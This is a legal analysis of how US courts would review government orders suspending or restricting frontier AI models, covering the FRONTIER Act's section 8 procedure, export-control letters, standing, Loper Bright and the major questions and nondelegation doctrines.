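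Suits for damages avoid most of the standing problem because the plaintiff has already been hurt. A House Democrat has circulated a draft bill to make such suits against AI developers easier, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. But damages suits come too late to prevent the harm, and they target the developer, not the agency that approved the model. The July FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from nearly all claims over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, unless a victim proved wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

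Congress has more freedom to decide who may take part in an agency hearing than who may sue, because Article III applies only to courts. It could admit a qualified safety group to Heron's licensing hearing and require the department to answer the group's evidence. As the nuclear cases show, becoming a party can also give the group a statutory right to seek review later, but it would still need an injury to use that right in court. A group without an injury would therefore have to rely mainly on the hearing, and its participation would cause some delay.

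A public advocate could do that work more consistently. Many American states already pay an official to represent consumers when an electricity company asks to raise its prices. An AI advocate could have the security clearance to read confidential test results and the staff to rerun the tests, which few campaign groups could match. Taking the department to court would be harder. In *Reynolds*, the Supreme Court noted that it had never treated an agency acting as a regulator or policymaker as a person "adversely affected", so Congress would have to expressly grant the advocate the power to sue. Even then, a judge might doubt that one federal official suing another is a genuine case, particularly if the president could fire the advocate for suing.

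English courts are more open to outsiders, though EU courts generally are not. A claimant needs only a "sufficient interest". In 1993 a judge let Greenpeace challenge permits for a nuclear reprocessing plant at Sellafield, partly because 2,500 of its supporters lived in the region and might otherwise have had no effective way to bring the issue to court. Greenpeace lost on the merits. The following year, the World Development Movement, a campaign group, won its challenge to British aid for a dam in Malaysia. The court counted it in the group's favour that no other responsible challenger was likely to come forward, an argument the US Supreme Court rejected in *Alliance*.

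This openness has limits. In 2022 the High Court held that the Good Law Project, a campaign group, lacked standing to challenge how the government made several pandemic appointments. Claimants also need the court's permission to proceed, must normally file within three months, and risk paying the government's costs if they lose. These rules let a judge reject a weak case early without deciding whether a catastrophe is likely enough to count as an injury.

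## Laws and practices that keep decisions out of court

Even a company that clearly has standing may be unable to get a court to hear its case if Congress has barred or postponed review. Officials can get a similar result without a statute by asking a developer to hold back a model and never issuing an order.

### How clearly Congress has to write

Courts presume that Congress wants people to be able to challenge agency action in court. In 2007 the EPA ordered Michael and Chantell Sackett to restore an Idaho building lot that it considered a protected wetland. The agency argued that they could not contest the order until it sued them. Meanwhile, possible penalties grew by up to $75,000 a day. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), the Supreme Court unanimously let the couple sue at once, because it found nothing in the Clean Water Act that overcame the presumption.

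Congress must be especially clear if it wants to block constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the CIA had dismissed a covert technician after he told the agency he was gay. The statute let the director dismiss anyone whenever he thought it advisable in the national interest. The Supreme Court held that this gave judges no standard for reviewing the dismissal under the APA, but that the technician could still claim it violated the Constitution. If the statute had barred constitutional claims too, the Court would have had to decide whether Congress can bar them, which it preferred not to do.

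Congress can delay court review of a constitutional claim more easily than it can bar review altogether. In *Elgin v. Department of the Treasury* (2012), men who had lost federal jobs because they had not registered for the draft argued that the registration law discriminated by sex. The Court required them to go to a personnel board first, and it refused to apply *Webster*'s strict rule because they could eventually take the argument to an appeals court.

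Some claims, however, can go to court before the agency rules. When the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Axon, which makes Tasers, over its purchase of a competitor, the company argued that the commission's in-house judges had unconstitutional protection from dismissal. In *Axon v. FTC* (2023), the Supreme Court let Axon take that claim straight to a district court, because a later appeal could not undo the harm of going through an illegitimate proceeding. Justice Elena Kagan distinguished this from a complaint about how an agency has used its power in a particular case, which ordinarily has to wait until the agency has ruled.

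### Breaking the rule and arguing later

A company could also disobey an order, wait for the government to sue or prosecute, and then argue that the order was unlawful, but Congress can take that defence away. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), prosecutors charged Albert Yakus, a beef seller, with exceeding a wartime price ceiling. The statute gave sellers 60 days to protest to the price administrator and then seek review in a special court, and it barred every other court from considering whether a ceiling was valid. Yakus had not protested, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction without letting him attack the ceiling. It also accepted that no court could suspend a ceiling during a challenge, because Congress could reasonably decide that wartime inflation was the greater danger.

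Courts interpret limits on judicial review narrowly. In *Adamo Wrecking Co. v. United States* (1978), a demolition company was charged with violating a federal asbestos rule. The Clean Air Act barred defendants from contesting an "emission standard" that they could have challenged earlier, within a 30-day window. The Supreme Court held that a rule about how to demolish a building was not an emission standard, so the company could contest it.

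*McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) made the default rule more favourable to defendants. A chiropractic practice had sued over unwanted faxed advertisements, and the trial judge felt bound by a federal agency's view that the law did not cover faxes received online. Parties could challenge the agency's order directly only in an appeals court, and only within 60 days. The Supreme Court held that a judge in an enforcement case may still decide whether the agency read the statute correctly, unless Congress has expressly ruled that out.

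Deadlines for suing have loosened as well. Plaintiffs generally have six years to sue the federal government, and in *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024) the Supreme Court held that this period begins when a rule injures the plaintiff. The ruling allowed a truck stop that opened in 2018 to challenge a 2011 rule on debit-card fees. If an AI statute set no deadline of its own, a developer that first came under a 2027 rule in 2034 could sue until 2040. Congress can prevent this by requiring every challenge within, say, 60 days of a rule's publication, but then a start-up founded later may never get to contest the rule directly.

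### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, July 2026) combines several of these methods. Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if the developer uses it only internally.

A catastrophic risk is defined as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm, and it is imminent if it is "present or impending". Read literally, the risk has to exist now, but the harm could be years away. A judge might require more urgency because section 8 is about emergencies, but the Secretary would have a good argument from the text.

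The Secretary could begin by issuing a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, without a finished technical assessment. Before the order, the developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explained in writing why the danger was too imminent to wait. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on Larkfield, whose model Heron is already on sale, and Larkfield waits until the deadline to request a hearing.

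| Day | What happens | Can a court suspend the order? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect | No, except on certain constitutional claims |
| 10 | Last day for Larkfield to request an expedited hearing | No, with the same exception |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to hold the hearing and rule | No, with the same exception |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it | Yes, if there is a final order |
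| 55 | If Larkfield sued on day 45, the court must have set a timetable | Yes |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it on a new finding | Yes |

Larkfield could speed this up. If it applied on day 0, the ruling would be due by day 30, and the provisional order would lapse no more than a week later. If it did not apply, the Secretary could issue a final order from day 11, and Larkfield could be in court a month earlier than in the table. But Larkfield would then give up the hearing, where the department must hand over all the information the Secretary relied on. The Secretary would also have no duty to issue a final order quickly, or at all.

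Once an order is final, only the federal district court in Washington could review it, and the D.C. Circuit would hear any appeal. That would avoid the split that Anthropic's two cases produced. The court would have to move as fast as possible but would have no deadline, so a 90-day order could expire before the judge ruled. Each renewal would count as a new final order, which Larkfield could challenge separately.

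### A shutdown that simply lapses

The bill lets judges consider a provisional order only after a final order has followed it. If the Secretary never issued a final order, no court would review Heron's 45-day shutdown on ordinary grounds such as poor reasoning or missing evidence. A Secretary who suspected that the evidence would not hold up in court could therefore keep Heron off the market for 45 days without issuing a final order. Commerce's 18-day restriction on Fable 5 would have ended before a hearing ruling was due, even if Anthropic had applied on the first day.

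The bill would bar the Secretary from issuing a second provisional order over substantially the same conduct unless the facts were materially different. But the Secretary would be the first to judge whether they were, and one new test result might be enough to justify another 45 days. Congressional committees would receive each order within three days and an explanation within seven days of its lapse. The bill requires publication only of final orders, however, so the public might never learn about a provisional one.

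Suppose that Larkfield's chief executive criticised the Secretary at a Senate hearing, and a leaked email described the order as payback. The bill preserves claims that section 8 itself, or "the structure or authority of the Secretary under this Act", violates the Constitution. Axon brought claims of these kinds, but Larkfield would be claiming that the Secretary misused a power that may be valid. It could argue that no official has authority to retaliate, but the words "under this Act" more naturally refer to the authority Congress granted.

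*Webster* gives Larkfield a better argument, though perhaps not immediately. On day 3, the government could reply that the bill only postpones Larkfield's claim, as in *Elgin*. By day 46, if the order has lapsed with no final order, that reply no longer works because Larkfield has no later proceeding in which to raise the claim. The government would then have to argue that Congress meant to eliminate the claim altogether. The bill's list of permitted constitutional claims suggests that Congress meant to exclude others, but a judge could still find that evidence too indirect and hear the case.

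Larkfield might gain little by then. Courts usually dismiss a dispute over an expired order as moot, although they make an exception for short-lived actions that are likely to happen again to the same party. The APA does not provide damages, and in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Supreme Court refused to let people sue federal officials personally for retaliating against their speech. At most, Larkfield could realistically expect a declaration that the Secretary acted unlawfully, which might deter a second order.

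Disobeying the provisional order to get a hearing would be reckless. The civil penalty is up to $10 million a day for each violation, or $450 million over 45 days, and a wilful violation could mean ten years in prison. The bill expressly bars courts from re-examining a final order in an enforcement case, as Congress may do under *McLaughlin*, but it has no matching sentence about provisional orders. A defendant could cite *Adamo* to argue that this omission allows them to challenge a provisional order in an enforcement case, while the government would point to the general ban on reviewing such orders.

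A cloud company that hosts Heron might need that defence more than Larkfield does. The order binds anyone who knows about it and acts in concert with the developer, but only the developer can ask for the expedited hearing.

### The Secretary's burden and the exclusivity clause

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define the term, but in federal contracting, where officials use the same standard to suspend a supplier, it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, roughly what police need for an arrest. If courts borrowed that meaning, the Secretary's burden would be light. The Secretary could also choose the hearing officer and would make the final determination, so Larkfield would be asking the official who issued the order to reverse it. The government would have a further advantage in court, where a judge could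 set aside a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

Developers would benefit in return, because section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A restriction imposed on that ground by any other route would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue at once. Officials would therefore have a sensible incentive to use section 8, which would leave them largely free of court review for up to 45 days.

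The exclusivity clause has two weaknesses. It applies only when imminent catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason for acting, so officials could cite foreign policy or a less urgent danger and rely on export law as before. It also conflicts with the ban on reviewing provisional orders. If the Secretary gave Larkfield no notice and did not explain the omission in writing, the order would not comply with section 8. The exclusivity clause seems to let Larkfield sue in that case, but the ban seems to block the suit until there is a final order. Congress should decide which provision prevails so that lawyers don't have to argue about it during an emergency.

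There are good reasons to make courts wait. In the first days of an emergency, the evidence may be incomplete, and a judge who had never seen a dangerous model could restore access to it based on a few affidavits. A hearing within about a month would give both sides a better record. *Yakus* also suggests that Congress may make companies bear the losses from an order while its validity is uncertain, although the Court decided that case during World War II.

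But this argument justifies stopping courts only from suspending an order, not from ruling after it has expired, when a ruling can't slow any response. Congress could bar ordinary suspensions during the 45 days and still let developers ask a court to declare an expired order unlawful. It could also allow an early challenge based on specific evidence of retaliation, such as the leaked email. Every developer would be tempted to allege retaliation, so the judge should be able to reject an accusation made without evidence and not delay the order.

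The Office of Rep. Trahan described the hearing, the exclusive court and the government's burden in its July summary, but did not mention the ban on reviewing provisional orders. A lawmaker who read only the summary could easily have assumed that a developer was allowed to go to court on the first day.

### The revised bill and the SAFE AI Act

Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. The July version barred states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosures, audits and incident reports. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, as Hashim and colleagues note. Section 8's exclusivity clause, as written in July, restrains only federal officials. If that clause is unchanged, a state could still restrict a model under its own law, and the dispute would not have to go to the Washington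 court.

Hashim and colleagues compare the bills' testing rules, safety standards and treatment of state law, but not their provisions on court review. Their comparison therefore does not show whether the July calendar or the ban on early review survived the revision unchanged.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) outlines the SAFE AI Act, whose sponsors promised "due process" and a targeted emergency power. Jacobs said the power is for stopping models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". On its face, this is stricter than the July FRONTIER definition because the danger itself must be immediate. The announcement does not specify a hearing deadline, a court or a standard of review.

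If the final statute left those matters out, the ordinary rules would apply, which favor developers more than section 8 does. Larkfield could argue that an order halting Heron was final as soon as it took effect, sue under the APA in any district court where venue is proper, and ask for a stay the same day. The government would probably reply that a temporary order is not final, but *Sackett* shows that courts look at what an order requires people to do. A judge could then suspend the order within days, a risk the July FRONTIER text was meant to avoid.

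The omission is more serious because most of the SAFE AI Act's other measures come only after an 18-month wait. During that period, the Secretary might have to halt a model before any federal standards existed for judging it, and a reviewing court would have little to consider besides the Secretary's own explanation.

### Export orders

The 2018 export-control statute exempts most export decisions from APA review and from the APA's rulemaking procedures (50 U.S.C. 4821). A company that receives a letter restricting its model therefore can't bring the usual claim that the decision was arbitrary and capricious.

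The statute gives a company accused of breaking an export order more procedural protection than one that obeys. The department must offer the accused company a formal hearing on the record before imposing a civil penalty. But a wilful violation can also bring up to 20 years in prison, so few executives would break an order to get that hearing.

Courts should still be able to hear constitutional claims, because the exemption does not mention them and *Webster* requires Congress to be explicit if it wants to bar them. Anthropic could have argued that 90 minutes' notice denied it due process, or that the letter was retaliation.

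A company can also claim that the department acted entirely outside its legal powers, which lawyers call an *ultra vires* claim. These claims rarely succeed, and in *NRC v. Texas* the Supreme Court compared them to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate last throw in American football. Changji Esquel, a Chinese yarn maker, made such a claim after the department restricted exports to it over alleged forced labour, arguing that the statute did not allow restrictions based on human-rights abuses. The D.C. Circuit rejected its request for an injunction in 2022 because the company had not shown a clear violation of a specific statutory command.

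Congress exempted export controls from APA review because decisions about which foreign buyers may have missile parts or advanced chips depend on diplomacy and secret intelligence, and buyers could learn from a long public process what to stockpile. Those reasons are much weaker when a restriction on foreign users makes a developer withdraw a model from Americans as well. Congress could keep the exemption for ordinary exports and restore APA review for orders that have this effect.

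### Requests that leave nothing to challenge

OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request, without even a letter it could challenge in court. A request that a company is free to refuse has no legal consequences, so it is not final agency action, even if refusing would be unwise. OpenAI had reason to comply because the Commerce Department had shown with Fable 5 two weeks earlier how quickly it could act against a developer, and OpenAI would soon need the government's goodwill for its next model.

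Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the executive order behind the voluntary testing scheme relies on broad executive discretion and is meant to avoid judicial accountability. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that government testers and developers may disagree about how serious a vulnerability is or how to fix it. The Center says it is unclear what happens if they still disagree when the 30 days run out.

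In October the administration still had not published its framework for reviewing models, so it was unclear which models the framework covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued to enforce a request for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Freedom-of-information law is unusually open to outsiders, because anyone refused a record has enough of an injury to sue. But the government can withhold properly classified material, and obtaining the documents would not change any decision about a model.

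When officials use pressure to suppress speech, a company or its customers may have a constitutional claim even without a formal order. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the case to proceed, holding that officials may criticise and persuade but may not threaten one private party to punish another's speech. The Court considered Vullo's tone, her power over the insurer, whether the insurer saw a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences. But in 2025 an appeals court decided that Vullo was immune from damages because earlier cases had not made it clear enough that her alleged conduct was illegal.

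*Vullo* would be a good precedent for Larkfield if an official privately threatened its cloud supplier because Larkfield had criticised the president. It fits GPT-5.6 less well, because a request to delay a launch while testers look for cyber risks is not obviously aimed at anyone's speech, unless courts treat releasing a model as speech. Customers who had to wait would also need to prove that the government caused the delay. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social-media users could not show this because the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts. A cautious developer may also have its own reasons for a slow launch.

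A developer might reasonably prefer an informal request to a formal order. OpenAI's wait was short, and the company avoided a public finding that its model was dangerous. But informal requests disadvantage people not involved in the talks, including a rival who cannot tell whether officials gave OpenAI easier terms.

The July FRONTIER Act might have covered some of these requests. Its exclusivity clause applies to any federal action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, which is broad enough to include a phone call. OpenAI could then have asked a court to declare the request unlawful, though a company that had just agreed to cooperate would have had little reason to. Requiring officials to put every such request in writing, with reasons and an end date, would help more because it would not depend on a developer's willingness to sue.

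## Whether the agency has the power it claims

A developer challenging an order in court can argue that its model is safe, but then it has to dispute test results with the government's experts. It can also argue that no statute gave the agency power to issue the order. If the judge agrees, the order is invalid even if the model is dangerous. The result often depends on who decides what a statute means and how explicitly Congress has to grant the power.

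### From *Chevron* to *Loper Bright*

For forty years agencies had an advantage in these disputes because of *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). The case concerned whether the EPA could treat a whole factory as one "stationary source" of pollution, which let the owner add equipment without a new permit if total emissions did not rise. The Supreme Court set out a two-step test, in which a judge first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question. If it had, the judge followed what Congress had decided. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any permissible reading the agency offered, even if the judge would have read the law differently.

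The U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended *Chevron* deference. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, relied on the APA, which requires the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". The APA requires judges to defer to agencies on facts and policy but has no such rule for legal questions. Roberts also rejected *Chevron*'s premise that Congress leaves a statute ambiguous because it wants the agency to choose. He reasoned that many ambiguities are accidental and that judges are skilled at resolving them. Judges must now find the single best reading of the statute.

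An agency's view can still persuade a judge, especially if the agency has held it consistently and it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. Congress can also expressly leave a choice to the agency. The judge then decides how far that choice extends and whether the agency reasoned sensibly within those limits.

Suppose Larkfield seeks approval for Heron under a law that bars models that give attackers "substantial assistance". The judge decides whether explaining an already published software flaw counts, because that is a legal question. If the law added "as the Secretary defines by rule", the Secretary could choose among reasonable definitions, but a definition that covered spell-checking an attacker's emails would not be reasonable.

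### How agencies have fared since

*Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) examines 91 decisions from the first 14 months after the ruling. Goodwin and Holm work for the Center for Progressive Reform, which generally favours regulation. They counted a decision as a win for the agency whenever the court accepted the agency's reading of the statute, even if the court struck down the rule for another reason.

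| How the court resolved the question | Cases | Agency wins |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier precedent settled it | 5 | 5 |
| The statute was unambiguous | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| Congress had given the agency discretion | 18 | 16 (89%) |
| The court found the best reading itself | 49 | 27 (55%) |
| All cases | 91 | 52 (57%) |

Barnett and Walker (2017), in *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, found that appeals courts upheld 71 percent of 1,558 agency interpretations between 2003 and 2013. Agencies' success rate was nearly 25 percentage points higher when the courts applied *Chevron* than when they didn't. The 71 percent includes cases with and without *Chevron*, so it is the fairer figure to compare with 57 percent.

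However, the drop may not measure the effect of *Loper Bright*. *Deference Realities* (2026), a study of about 500,000 appellate cases, warns that simple inferences from win rates can be wrong for many reasons. For example, companies may now bring cases they would once have thought hopeless. The table's categories also overlap with the results, because a judge who finds that Congress gave the agency discretion has already decided most of the case in the agency's favour.

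Advocates interpret the figures differently. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) attributes the lower rate to judges properly correcting agencies that had exceeded their authority. In January, a Justice Department attorney stressed that appeals courts had mostly upheld agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes (Lucero, 2026, *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says*).

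An AI regulator would start at a disadvantage compared with environmental agencies. Harvard EELP's *Mapping Agency Authority in Environmental Law Post-Loper Bright* catalogued more than 1,500 provisions in nine environmental statutes that give agencies discretion. Congress has not yet passed a comparable law on frontier AI, so officials have to rely on discretion granted by statutes about other subjects.

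### Major questions

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims an extraordinary power must point to clear authorisation from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the statute let the EPA set limits for power plants based on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency had counted moving electricity generation from coal to cleaner sources as a "system". Six justices accepted that the word could literally cover this but held that Congress would not have granted the power to force a national move away from coal in such vague language.

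The doctrine does not require Congress to name every measure an agency may take. On the same day in January 2022, the Court blocked a vaccine-or-test rule for 84 million workers but allowed a vaccine requirement for staff at federally funded health facilities. Neither of the statutes the agencies relied on mentioned such a requirement, but protecting patients from infection was closer to what the health department ordinarily did.

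In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the major questions doctrine in a case about presidential power. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Trump relied on those words to impose tariffs on goods from almost every country. The Court ruled against him six to three, but only Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on the doctrine. They noted that no president had used the law for tariffs in nearly fifty years and that Congress usually capped the tariffs it authorised.

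Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. Kagan combined the provision's nine verbs with its eleven objects to get 99 possible actions, and observed that none of the other 98 raises revenue. Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented. They accepted the doctrine in domestic cases, but thought that it did not apply to foreign affairs and that the tariffs would satisfy it anyway.

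Even the doctrine's supporters disagree about what it is. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, notes that justices embraced it in different ways in four opinions. Gorsuch treats it as a rule that protects Congress's power by requiring specific language. Barrett treats it as part of reading words in context, and for her less obvious clues can be enough. She might therefore uphold an AI order that rested on a general phrase and a favorable statutory history, while Gorsuch might reject it.

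### How much Congress may hand over

Under the nondelegation doctrine, courts decide whether Congress was allowed to give the power away at all. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has required a statute to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the official who uses the power. The Court has found that principle missing only twice, both times in 1935.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), challengers attacked the charges that telephone companies pay to subsidise service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Congress had set no rate or cap, but Kagan, writing for six justices, upheld the scheme because Congress had specified whom the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could charge and which services it could support, and had limited it to raising a "sufficient" amount. The Court read "sufficient" as setting both a maximum and a minimum.

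The challengers also objected that a private company calculated how much money the fund needed. The Court found no unlawful delegation, because the company only advised and the FCC kept the final decision. Under an AI bill that relies on private testers, a verification organisation could likewise recommend that the Commerce Department refuse Heron, but a law that made its recommendation binding would be much easier to attack.

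A law that lets officials suspend a model over a defined catastrophic risk gives them more guidance than many standards the Court has upheld, such as regulating "in the public interest". Nondelegation is therefore a weaker objection to such a law than the other two doctrines, at least for now. Three justices dissented in *Consumers' Research*, and Thomas suggested in the tariff case that nondelegation is partly about due process. If so, the doctrine might restrict an order to shut down an American company's product more tightly than a charge on imports.

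### The dispute over national security

Kavanaugh argued in his dissent that Congress writes foreign-affairs laws broadly on purpose, so a judge who demands precise wording defeats its intention. He correctly counted six justices who would not apply the major questions doctrine in foreign affairs: the three dissenters, and the three who don't accept it anywhere. But those last three, Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson, still voted against the president. To win their votes for an AI order, the government would need a statute that supports the order on an ordinary reading.

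Roberts rejected an exception for emergencies. He quoted Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", and pointed out that the first IEEPA emergency, declared over the Iranian hostage crisis, is still in force. He also rejected an exception for foreign affairs, at least for tariffs, because the Constitution gives the power to impose them in peacetime to Congress alone.

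Gorsuch's position lies between the two and would treat some of the government's AI orders differently from others. He suggested that the doctrine may have less force where the president also has constitutional power over the subject, such as when acting as commander in chief. The Pentagon's refusal to use Claude fits that description, but an order that stops Larkfield from serving American hospitals does not, because regulating commerce is Congress's job. A ban on foreign users is harder to classify, since Congress regulates foreign commerce but presidents conduct foreign relations. Kavanaugh would probably exempt such a ban from the doctrine even if Americans also lost access, because he thinks most security measures have domestic effects.

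The nondelegation doctrine is also looser in foreign affairs. In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), the Court upheld a law that let the president ban arms sales to two countries at war. Kavanaugh cites the case to support a broad rule for foreign affairs. Gorsuch replies that the law covered one class of goods and required a factual finding, so the case hardly supports delegating power over everything that touches another country.

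### Is remote use of a model an export?

The June letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cited a section of the 2018 export-control statute on emerging technologies and a regulation on foreign military intelligence.

The Commerce Department often restricts single exporters through "is-informed" letters like the Anthropic directive, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains. Singling out one company was therefore not the directive's main weakness. The emerging-technology section (50 U.S.C. 4817) expressly mentions informing a person in this way. But it covers technology that officials have identified through an interagency process that includes public comment, so the department would have to show that the models had been through that process.

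The order's breadth is harder to defend. The regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, concerns military-intelligence users and uses in listed countries such as China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreign national. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for concern, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. The government could answer that a Russian intelligence officer can pose as a Canadian customer. That might justify identity checks, but it is a weaker reason to ban an accountant in Toronto whose identity Anthropic has confirmed.

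The most basic question is whether using a model over the internet is an export. Under the statute, a company exports an item by sending it out of the country, or by releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Anthropic's customers send a question and receive an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers.

The department's past practice helps the company. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, its export bureau treated remote use of software as outside the controls if no technology or source code was transferred, according to Mayer Brown. In 2016 the bureau added that potential access to technology is not in itself a release.

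The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a large number of another model's answers. If enough answers can reproduce much of what a model does, access starts to look like a transfer. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, but the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country still exclude the finished program. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat a release of the model.

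A better theory is that the answers themselves are the export. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably includes some model outputs. If Heron sent a user in Moscow working code for a missile's guidance system, calling its product a "software service" would be a poor defence. Just Security notes that today's models can probably produce controlled technical information. But this theory supports a ban only on dangerous answers. To extend it to every answer, the department would have to show that the company's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous ones. The *Harvard Law Review* points out that the letter covered the models and never identified the controlled items.

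In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Opponents of the letter cite the bill as a sign that the department lacks this power today. The bill is modest evidence, because legislators also pass bills to remove doubt about powers an agency already has.

On an ordinary reading, the company has the better argument. The department could ask the court to defer to its reading of its own regulations, which *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) still allows in narrow circumstances. But the reading must be a considered position that doesn't unfairly surprise people, and a confidential letter that departs from three published opinions is unlikely to qualify. If the major questions doctrine applied, the novelty of the claim would also hurt the government, although controlling sensitive technology is clearly within the department's expertise. The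 power to control remote use of any American software would be "major", even if two models being offline for 18 days might not seem so.

A challenger with a strong reading of the statute may still lose, because *Loper Bright* interprets the APA, whose review provisions do not cover most export decisions. The challenger may have only an *ultra vires* claim, which requires more than a better reading of the statute. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, alleging that the order exceeded the export statute (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). The department lifted the restriction a week later.

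The government could try to use IEEPA instead, and the tariff ruling does not prevent that. The act lets presidents "prohibit" transactions as well as regulate them, and cutting off a foreign user looks more like Kagan's other 98 actions than a tax does. But the government would have to show that a foreign national has an interest in the property involved, and the act protects "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. The *Harvard Law Review* considers IEEPA an even weaker basis than export law.

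### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put defence orders first and "allocate" materials, services and facilities as he considers necessary for national defence. In February, Hegseth threatened to use it to obtain Claude without restrictions. The power to prioritise orders applies more clearly to a product the company already sells than to a different one it would have to make. Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject an order for an item it does not supply, and Anthropic could argue that it does not supply an unrestricted Claude.

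Using the act to shut a model down would stretch it further, though there is some basis for doing so. Under Commerce's regulations, an allocation order can require a company to stop producing something, and the act's phrase about what the president considers necessary gives wide discretion. In the tariff case, Roberts pointed to similar wording in another trade law to explain why that law authorised import fees and IEEPA did not.

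However, the president may use these powers to control general distribution in the civilian market only after finding that a material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the military's needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting normal supply. Officials who suspend Heron because it is dangerous are not trying to save scarce supplies for the military. They might have a case if they needed its computing capacity during a war. Even without the major questions doctrine, the act probably doesn't give them a general safety power.

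### Writing a power that survives

An express power to suspend models would remove most of these arguments, but small changes in its wording would still determine how much the judge decides. Suppose the Secretary suspends Heron because its successor might help someone build a biological weapon in two years.

| Wording | What the judge decides | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "Regulate frontier models to protect national security" | Whether a general verb clearly includes a shutdown | Uncertain |
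| "Suspend a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk" | What "imminent" means, and whether a successor's danger counts | The power is clear, but this order probably fails |
| The same, with "imminent" as the Secretary defines it by rule | Whether the definition is reasonable | Depends on the rule, which could cover steps that nobody can reverse but not every distant danger |
| "Suspend any model when the Secretary considers it necessary" | Whether Congress may delegate so much, and whether the Secretary gave a rational reason | The order has its best chance, and so does a nondelegation claim |

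The July FRONTIER Act comes closest to the second row. It names the power and defines the harm, so it should withstand most challenges under the major questions and nondelegation doctrines. But it defines "imminent" loosely, so judges would probably have to decide how near the danger must be.

The Great American AI Act, an earlier discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan, would have required outside audits and let officials write rules "reasonably necessary" to run the auditing system. But it did not clearly set out what would happen if an auditor found a company's precautions inadequate. Bullock warns that courts have been sceptical of agencies that use broad rulemaking powers to fill such gaps, and recommends a clear enforcement provision. Without one, a rule that blocked Heron after a bad audit would be an obvious target for a legal challenge.

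A number in a statute can cause the opposite problem by being too clear. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the EPA had replaced statutory thresholds of 100 or 250 tons of pollution a year with a far higher one for greenhouse gases, because the original figures would have covered a huge number of small businesses. The Supreme Court held that an agency cannot rewrite a number Congress chose. If a law covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, officials could not use it against an equally dangerous model trained with fewer, unless the law also let them change the threshold.

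### Who should act when a statute is out of date

Gorsuch defends these doctrines because they make Congress decide. Legislation forces people who disagree to bargain, and the resulting laws tend to last, so businesses can plan around them. Mistaken grants of power are also hard to undo. If a court reads an old law to allow AI shutdowns, Congress can take that power back only by passing a new law, which the president who holds it can veto. The improvised Fable letter supports this view.

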